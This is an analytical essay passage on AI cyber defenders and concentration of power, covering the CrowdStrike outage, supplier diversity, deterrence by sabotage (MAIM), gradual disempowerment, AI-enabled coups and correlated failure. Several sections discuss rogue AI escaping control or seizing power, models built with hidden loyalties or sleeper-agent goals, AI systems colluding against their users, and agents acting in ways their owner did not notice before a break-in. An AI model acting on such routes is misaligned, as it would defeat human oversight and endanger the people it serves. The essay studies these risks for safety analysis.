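CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, the fault had affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Many machines could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so somebody had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. If that took 15 minutes per machine, repairing 8.5 million would take about 2.1 million hours, though the true total was lower because some machines recovered after repeated restarts.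 Six days later CrowdStrike reported that more than 97 per cent of its Windows sensors were running again.

The damage was so large because one company had privileged access to millions of machines and changed them all at nearly the same time. No attacker or AI caused it, but a company that supplies AI agents to defend live networks could be in the same position. A bad model update could lead agents in a thousand hospitals to isolate healthy servers on the same morning, even if it crashed nothing. The June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a different kind of failure, because customers lost the models but their computers kept working. Organizations that rely on an AI supplier have to prepare for both.

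CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages and gives customers more control over when they install them, but customers who get a file later wait longer for protection against a new attack. The company also belongs to both Glasswing and Daybreak, and Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* reports that partners will use the models to protect their customers. Small organizations may therefore get the strongest AI through the same few security companies that already have deep access to their machines.

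### What the remedies cost

Using several suppliers protects against losing one. Suppose two services are each unavailable 1 per cent of the time, independently of each other. A hospital that can use either will have no service for about one hour a year, compared with 88 hours if it has only one. But if each supplier has a 2 per cent chance a year of letting an intruder into the hospital's network, connecting both raises the risk from 2 per cent to about 4 per cent. The hospital can reduce this risk by giving the second supplier no access until it is needed, though it then has to test regularly that it can switch over. Two American suppliers also offer little protection against a US government order that covers both.

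In her blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra worries that one AI company could pull so far ahead that everyone would depend on it for protection. Keeping several companies level would prevent this, but she points out that a close race leaves them less time to make their models safe. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, which would stop them from keeping the best defence for themselves. This rule would also have forbidden Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview in April, so attackers would have got the model at the same time as defenders.

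Open-weight models, like the one Hugging Face turned to in July, give defenders a tool that no company or government can switch off. Using an already public model adds little danger, apart from the chance that its maker hid something in it, but it will be some months behind the frontier. Publishing a stronger model for defenders is much riskier, because attackers can retrain it for attacks even if its developer trained it only to detect and repair flaws.

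A country could build its own system, and *Sovereign by necessity* suggests some may have to. This would protect its hospitals from a foreign government's decisions, but few countries could afford a model as good as the best American ones. A weaker model that is always available might still be the better choice for routine monitoring. A country could instead pay a foreign company to keep a copy of the company's model on domestic servers. Each copy would give spies another place to steal the model from, and the United States could forbid the export. Either way, the national government would be able to decide which of its own organizations get the defence.

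Public access for small defenders, perhaps through subsidized scanning, would help the firms that the programmes leave out. Direct access to the models would be hard to police. If one account in a thousand belonged to an attacker or had a stolen password, a group of 200 accounts would probably include none of these, while a group of 200,000 would include about 200. Giving small firms patches and alerts instead of the model avoids most of that danger, and finished patches would be easier for them to use. They would still need somebody to install the patches, so part of the subsidy should probably pay for people to do that.

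A law guaranteeing continuous service could require a supplier to give notice, for example 30 days, before withdrawing a model. This would have spared Anthropic's customers the sudden loss in June, if the law had also bound the government. However, if attackers really had found a way to misuse the model, they could have kept misusing it for those 30 days. It seems better to guarantee a fallback than the newest model. The supplier could then withdraw a dangerous version immediately but would have to keep an older one running.

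That still leaves the hospital dependent on the supplier's servers and on a government that could withdraw the older model too. The hospital can prepare by switching off its AI for a day, with staff ready to switch it back on, and checking whether its analysts and fixed rules still catch a test intruder. The hospital is less well protected that day, but if the intruder gets through, the hospital discovers its reliance on AI during a planned exercise.

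## Whether AI defenders add up to a concentration of power

A hospital hands over a little authority when it lets an AI agent isolate its servers, and so does a navy when it switches on a Phalanx gun. The last step of the four-step argument is that many such decisions together increase the power of AI systems and the people who run them. Some writers on AI safety welcome AI defenders anyway because they doubt that people could withstand a hostile AI without them, while others fear that the defenders or their owners would become the danger.

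### Capability, authority and the power of operators

A system's capability is what it could do if people let it. Its access and authority are what it has been given permission and means to do. Aggregate AI power is the total of this access and authority across all AI systems, whoever runs them. The operators' power is what companies, governments and commanders can achieve by directing, changing or withholding the systems. Each of these can grow while the others stay the same or shrink.

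| Event | Capability | Aggregate AI power | Power of operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic builds Mythos Preview and lets about fifty organizations scan code with it | Rises | Hardly changes | Rises for Anthropic |
| Ten thousand hospitals let a model they already use isolate machines (hypothetical) | Unchanged | Rises | Rises for the supplier if they rent the model, but not if each runs its own copy |
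| Moonshot publishes the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Unchanged at the frontier | Unchanged until people put it to work | Falls for companies with closed models |
| A US government order leads Anthropic to switch off two models | Unchanged | Falls | Rises for the government |

The total power held by AI systems is hard to measure, since permission to read a log and permission to fire a missile have no common unit. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision. A rough equivalent for cyber defence would be the number of live machines that AI is allowed to change without a person's approval.

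Even a perfect count of aggregate AI power would not measure how concentrated that power is. Suppose four suppliers' agents defend 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a country's machines. The chance that two machines picked at random have the same supplier is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 30 per cent. Economists use the same sum to measure market concentration. If the three largest suppliers all build on one company's model and the fourth uses a different one, the chance that two machines depend on the same model is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent. Aggregate AI power and the number of suppliers are the same in both cases, but in the second, one company could change the behaviour of nine machines in ten.

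### Using AI to harden the world

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for AI defenders on a much larger scale than a hospital network. He is worried about rogue AI, meaning AI that seeks power nobody meant to give it. AI companies increasingly use AI to build stronger AI, so each advance can speed up the next, and safety work that depends on human labour alone would probably fall behind. Carlsmith therefore wants to direct as much AI labour as possible into safety. He thinks the most important use is research on making AI itself safe, but he also wants AI to make the rest of the world harder to attack. It could:

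- secure software, so that a rogue AI can't easily escape or take over other computers;
- watch for signs of rogue AI;
- detect and block attempts to manipulate people;
- help develop cheap tests and vaccines against engineered diseases;
- compete in the economy, leaving less easy money and influence for a rogue AI to pick up, which he calls "eating free energy".

These measures increase the total power of AI systems by very different amounts. Secure software adds almost nothing once it is built, and monitoring gives AI systems access but little authority. The economic measure works only if well-behaved AI systems do a large share of the world's business, so the defence itself consists of AI gaining power. Carlsmith doubts that safety work should concentrate on this measure. He also mentions using AI in the armed forces to enforce limits on dangerous AI projects, but calls this one of the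 scariest applications.

The plan depends on what Carlsmith calls a "sweet spot", a period in which AI is capable enough to improve these defences radically but can't disempower humanity under the restrictions people place on it. There may be no such period, AI may pass through it too quickly for anyone to benefit, or people may fail to get useful work out of the AI during it. Leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are more pessimistic. As Carlsmith understands their view, people would first have to enhance human intelligence and use it to make AI safe, while pausing AI development for a long time.

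How long the sweet spot lasts depends on the models' authority as well as their capability. A model that can't disempower anyone from inside a test network might be able to if it already ran the defences of a thousand companies. Defenders could therefore end the sweet spot by delegating too much, even if the models stopped improving. Carlsmith recognizes a milder version of this danger, which he calls "harmful delegation". Even AI that behaves as intended can leave people more reliant on it and with a poorer understanding of the world, which makes losing control more likely later.

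In cybersecurity, the evidence from 2026 fits a sweet spot, though an uncomfortable one. People were able to stop the models that broke into real systems during tests, but the backlog of unrepaired flaws kept the improvement in security well short of radical.

### Defending within the limits that owners set

Defenders often hope that several imperfect layers of protection will work well together, because one layer may catch what another misses. This works less well if a rogue AI could take control in several ways, such as hacking, engineered disease, manipulating people or capturing weapons, because it needs only one of them to succeed. If defenders have a 99 per cent chance of blocking each of five such routes, independently of the others, they have a 95 per cent chance of blocking all five, but this falls to 59 per cent if their chance on each route is 90 per cent.

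A defending AI also has to obey the law, or its owner is liable. A rogue AI can copy itself onto any computer it breaks into and pay its helpers with stolen money. A company's defensive AI can't lawfully break into a data centre abroad to stop it, even if the rogue AI is certain to be there. The lawful AI has some advantages, including legitimate funding, public credibility and help from the authorities. A government could also give it police or military powers, but then much would depend on whether the defender was reliable.

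Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that AI working within such limits would be enough. In *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, he is "pretty strongly pessimistic" that people with AI helpers could defend themselves against an autonomous AI that ruthlessly seeks power, though he thinks reasonable people can disagree. He accuses some optimists of holding two incompatible pictures of AI, imagining it under extremely close human supervision when they think about safety but working at superhuman speed and scale when they think about competition. An AI that has to wait for a person to understand each step loses much of its speed.

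Byrnes expects people who let their AI make fast decisions that nobody fully understands to gain resources at the expense of people who don't, so the typical level of supervision "may very rapidly drop to zero". He thinks fully autonomous good AIs would have a better chance against bad ones because they could develop technology and improve themselves without waiting for anyone. On this account, though, an AI strong enough to defend people would be outside their control, and he expects people to lose their influence over the future within years of such AIs appearing, except where the AIs chose to preserve it.

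A cautious company might make the problem worse. Suppose it has a well-behaved AI and asks it how to stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. The answer might be to monitor every large computing cluster in the world, including secret military ones, or to let the AI redesign itself to work out a defence. Managers careful enough to have built a safe AI would probably refuse both and use it for cancer research instead. The danger also grows with the number of developers. If fifty developers each had an independent 2 per cent chance of building something disastrous, the chance that at least one would do so is about 64 per cent.

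The best reply is that much useful defence is local and legal. AI could look for new pathogens, repair software and guard laboratories without breaking into anything. The developer of a safe AI could also share its design, and rivals would have good reason to copy it instead of risking their own. A one-year head start might then be plenty. The disagreement is mostly about how bad a single failure would be. Local defences are not enough if one uncooperative country or one successful attack could doom everybody, but they could make a large difference if most attacks would be survivable, though damaging.

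No experiment has tested this, because no AI in 2026 was capable of the attacks Byrnes has in mind. In the closest case, commercial models' safeguards obstructed a legitimate defender, Hugging Face, although the company found another model and continued its work.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose stopping the most dangerous AI projects before anyone has to defend against them. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), concerns superintelligence, or AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the only state with superintelligence might be able to overpower every other state, and that its rivals could not trust it to hold back. They argue that rivals would therefore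 want to sabotage its project, and could, because the largest data centres are hard to hide, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.

MAIM is meant to turn this impulse into a more stable arrangement. States would agree on steps of escalation, talk regularly about which projects they would not tolerate, and let one another verify what they were doing. The main red line would be AI research that runs without people, with AI systems designing their successors. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose, since a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM a state would disable a rival's project before it was finished.

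The main objection is that states may not be able to tell when a rival has crossed a red line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI calls the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that it may be hard to tell who carried out an attack. Iskander Rehman of the research organization RAND and colleagues argue separately that a state that gives in to the threat loses its project anyway, so it has little to lose by carrying on.

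A small model shows how these objections are connected. Let *V* be what a state gains if its project succeeds, *s* the chance that rivals detect the project and stop it, and *c* any further penalty for being caught. Halting gains nothing and costs nothing. Carrying on is worth (1 − *s*) × *V* − *s* × *c* on average, so the threat deters only if

*c* > *V* × (1 − *s*) / *s*.

Rehman and colleagues say that if there is no further penalty, a state gains by carrying on whenever *s*, the chance that rivals detect and stop the project, is below 1. If rivals have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the project and a 95 per cent chance of stopping it once detected, *s* is about 0.9, and a penalty one ninth the size of the prize is enough to deter the state. If both chances are 70 per cent, *s* is 0.49, and the penalty has to be slightly larger than the prize. States that are less able to detect rival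 projects therefore have to threaten much worse things than sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that carried on would also have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and that its refusal to negotiate would justify stronger measures. They think vague red lines can work, pointing out that no state has taken down the US power grid by cyberattack even though nobody knows exactly what the response would be. They add that most projections put the time from fully automated research to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to act. These answers are reasonable on red lines but weaker on visibility, because the verification they hope for does not exist yet. Fujimoto and Benz note that progress in AI, unlike the production of nuclear weapons, can happen in small laboratories and computing clusters. OpenAI needed weeks to work out what its own agents were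 doing before the Hugging Face break-in, and a foreign intelligence service would presumably find such activity harder to interpret.

Sabotage also conflicts with Carlsmith's plan because it requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against protecting them in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. If AI made the world's software secure, cyberattacks on a rival's project would no longer work, and states that still wanted to stop it might have to bomb the data centre. Carlsmith mentions that better cybersecurity could have this drawback. Deterrence would also concentrate power in the few states with the spies and weapons to threaten an AI project.

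### Gradual loss of human influence

Most fears about AI power involve somebody trying to seize it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any such attempt. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people's interests reasonably well partly because they can't function without people. Once AI does the work, this pressure to serve people disappears. Voting and other formal controls might survive but be less effective.

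Defence is one of their main examples. A government depends on soldiers, police and intelligence officers, which restrains it in two ways. If it badly harms the people it recruits from, its forces may overthrow it or let others do so. Its forces can also refuse particular orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and better surveillance could let the government stop protests before they grew.

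Suppose an illegal order needs 1,000 soldiers, and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing and making the order public. If they decide independently, it is almost certain that at least one will. If five technicians can carry out the same order with machines, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Real soldiers influence one another, so the first figure is too high, but replacing them with machines still clearly removes a check on illegal orders. This can happen even if the machines are neither rogue nor very clever.

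Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to drive the change, since a country that relies on people for its defence may fall behind one that gives AI more power. The delegation game from the drone war shows when that pressure is strong. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that using one institution to restrain another can shift the problem to the institution doing the restraining. If a government runs a powerful AI system to protect its citizens from companies' AI, the citizens become more dependent on the government while it needs them less.

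Their evidence is mostly historical. States that live on oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens tend to be less responsive to them, and the need for workers and soldiers helped extend education and political rights elsewhere. These examples make the mechanism believable, but they can't show what would happen in a state that didn't need people to run its army, because even oil states do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. If progress slowed, or if AI proved reliable only in narrow jobs, armies would still need people.

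So far, automated defences have mostly replaced people at tasks where nobody valued a soldier's freedom to refuse. The Phalanx naval gun, for example, shoots down incoming missiles, which a human gunner would have no moral reason to spare. The argument that automation concentrates power by removing people who could refuse orders is stronger for surveillance, policing and weapons that attack people, which a state could also automate in the name of defence.

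### Seizure of power through AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, describes a much faster route, in which a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI company could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and identifies three sources of danger.

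One risk is AI that is loyal to a leader instead of the law. Anyone plotting to seize power has always needed other people, who may refuse to help or reveal the plot. A president could replace those people with AI systems trained to obey both the president and the law, before anyone has decided which takes priority when the two conflict.

AI could also have secret loyalties. A company's chief executive could order the AI systems that do its research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the generation after. Years later, an army might test the company's models, find nothing wrong and buy them. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until a chosen moment, but only as demonstrations.

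Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. They could use it to design weapons, plan a takeover or break into military robots that others had deployed. The restricted access programmes that AI companies run for defenders are a mild form of such exclusive access, because they admit many independent organizations.

In all of these cases the AI does what somebody wants, so making AI more obedient would not protect against them. The total power held by AI could also be quite small. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way, so AI authority over a modest part of one army might be enough. The same authority divided among AI systems at thousands of hospitals would be useless to a plotter who could not command those systems together.

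Its proposed remedies include testing models for hidden loyalties, giving several independent groups access to the strongest models, buying military AI from more than one supplier, and making sure that no single person directs enough military AI to stage a coup. Buying from several suppliers makes it more likely that at least one is disloyal. If each of three suppliers has a 2 per cent chance of hiding a loyalty in its product, the chance that at least one has done so is about 6 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a single supplier. But one disloyal supplier would then control a third of the force instead of all of it. The chance that all three are disloyal is eight in a million, if their loyalties are independent. Using three suppliers is worth the added risk, provided the other two-thirds of the force would oppose a coup.

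The coup scenarios assume AI well beyond what existed when Forethought wrote. Nobody has found a secret loyalty in a deployed military system, but one would be hard to find, so this is weak evidence that none exist. A supplier's terms of use can stop an official from misusing military AI, and Forethought recommends such terms. But they also give a private company a say over the armed forces, which the Pentagon objected to in its dispute with Anthropic.

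### The arithmetic of shared failure

AI defenders can also fail together without anyone intending it. If a hospital has three defences that each fail in 5 per cent of attacks, and the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125, or once in 8,000 attacks.

Now suppose that the three share a flaw, perhaps because they use the same model, and that with probability 0.02 an attack exploits it and defeats them all. Otherwise they fail independently, as before. The chance that all three fail is then

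0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0201,

which is about 161 times as high. The result hardly changes if the 5 per cent already includes the shared flaw. Each defence must then fail about 3.1 per cent of the time for other reasons, and joint failure is still about 160 times likelier than it would be with independent defences.

| Defences | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| One | 1 in 20 |
| Three, independent | 1 in 8,000 |
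| Three, with a 2% shared flaw | 1 in 50 |
| Ten, with a 2% shared flaw | 1 in 50 |
| Three, with a 0.2% shared flaw | 1 in 470 |
| Two with a 2% shared flaw, and an independent rule that fails 20% of the time | 1 in 220 |

Going from three defences to ten barely reduces the chance that they all fail together, because the shared flaw defeats all ten. Replacing one of the three with a much worse but independent defence cuts that chance by more than three quarters. A hospital that already has two AI defenders built on the same model may therefore gain more from adding a crude fixed rule than from adding a third defender built on that model.

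Sharing also changes how the damage is spread. Imagine 1,000 hospitals, each with three defences and each attacked once. If the defences all fail independently, there is about a 12 per cent chance that an intruder gets into at least one hospital, and it will usually be only one. If all the hospitals' defences share the flaw, there is a 2 per cent chance that every hospital is breached on the same day. Neighbouring hospitals could take in patients from one breached hospital, but not if they had all been breached too.

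The 2 per cent figure is invented, and nobody has published a good estimate for AI defenders. The CrowdStrike failure, and the Anthropic monitor that accepted its agent's false belief, suggest that the true figure is above zero. To measure it, testers could run the same attacks against several defenders and count how often they miss the same ones. If three defenders each miss 5 per cent of 10,000 attacks, and their failures are independent, about one attack should get past all three. If 200 do, the three are working mostly as a single defence.

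### Collusion between AI systems

Unlike shared failure, collusion would require AI systems to deliberately work together against the people they were meant to serve. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that this would be dangerous even if each AI were only about as capable as a person, because AIs could outnumber people and control more resources. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of such systems. If every defence used AI, those copies would also have access to the systems they needed to act against people.

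AI defenders would have to coordinate to combine their power, which is hard among systems that belong to rivals. An AI looking for accomplices can't easily tell another AI from an investigator posing as one. Methods that let AIs prove their intentions to each other, such as inspecting one another's code, would also help people inspect them. An AI defender would therefore risk being caught, and its owner would have good reason to watch it. These obstacles are much smaller for copies of one model run by one company, because the copies may reason alike and reach the same decision without communicating.

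The behaviour of OpenAI's agents before the Hugging Face break-in is evidence that AI systems can cooperate in ways their owner neither intends nor notices. But the agents all belonged to the same company and were pursuing a task it had set them. There was no comparable case in 2026 of defenders from rival companies cooperating against their users.

### Whether AIs with different owners check one another

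The most natural answer to all these dangers is to spread ownership of AI widely. If a hundred companies and governments run their own AI, each has a reason to expose the others' misbehaviour. The break-ins of 2026 offer some support for this, since Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI understood what its agents had done. But Google didn't disclose its own incidents until journalists asked, so this check works better when victims can see the intrusion or someone is obliged to report it.

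AI systems with different owners can still be alike. As the example of the four suppliers shows, separate products may depend on the same model, and even separately built models may learn the same mistakes from similar data. Owners can also share an interest. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and states all have reasons to replace people with AI, so rivalry between them could speed up the loss of human influence instead of preventing it. Rivalry is therefore fairly good protection against a coup or a rogue system, because these threaten the other owners too, but it is unlikely to stop a change that every owner expects to benefit from.

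### Whether narrow tools are enough

Another reply is that defenders can do without general AI agents, because a program that only recognizes drones can't plan a coup. Missile and drone defence support this reply, but on an office network, distinguishing a clerk from an intruder who has the clerk's password may require judgement about many kinds of evidence.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that a powerful AI could subvert a defence run from the top and turn it into a weapon, which is a reason to prefer narrow protection even where it is less convenient. He would rather make the world less vulnerable in the first place. A national system that can block any address, for example, is valuable to whoever captures it, whereas a secure program or a vaccine is of little use to an attacker. *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* quotes his argument but objects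 that the world can't always be made less vulnerable, and that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armour.

Each point seems right for different threats. The more a defence has to find and stop particular attackers, the more surveillance and force it needs, and the more dangerous it is in the wrong hands. Defenders can still limit that danger by giving a general model a narrow job. For example, an agent allowed to isolate only five machines an hour can do less harm where it is deployed, although stealing its model would be as dangerous as stealing any other copy.

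### Whether people can take authority back

If people can withdraw authority at any time, the amount they delegate may not matter much. There is good evidence that they can withdraw it quickly. Anthropic switched off two of its best models within hours in June 2026, and AISI stopped its tests just as fast in July, but both could stop without much harm. Withdrawing the Patriot crews' authority to fire in 2003 was safe only because no more missiles came.

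Withdrawal is therefore realistic as long as continuing to use the AI would do more harm than going without it. The harm from going without it tends to grow because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, once people expect AI to take over a task, firms and workers stop investing in the skills that task requires. Suppose a hospital group with 20 security analysts buys an AI defender and stops replacing the 15 per cent of analysts who leave each year. It has about nine left after five years and four after ten. In the first year, the group could manage if it switched the AI off during a scare. In the tenth, it would still have the legal right and the technical means to do so, but about four analysts would have to do the work of 20.
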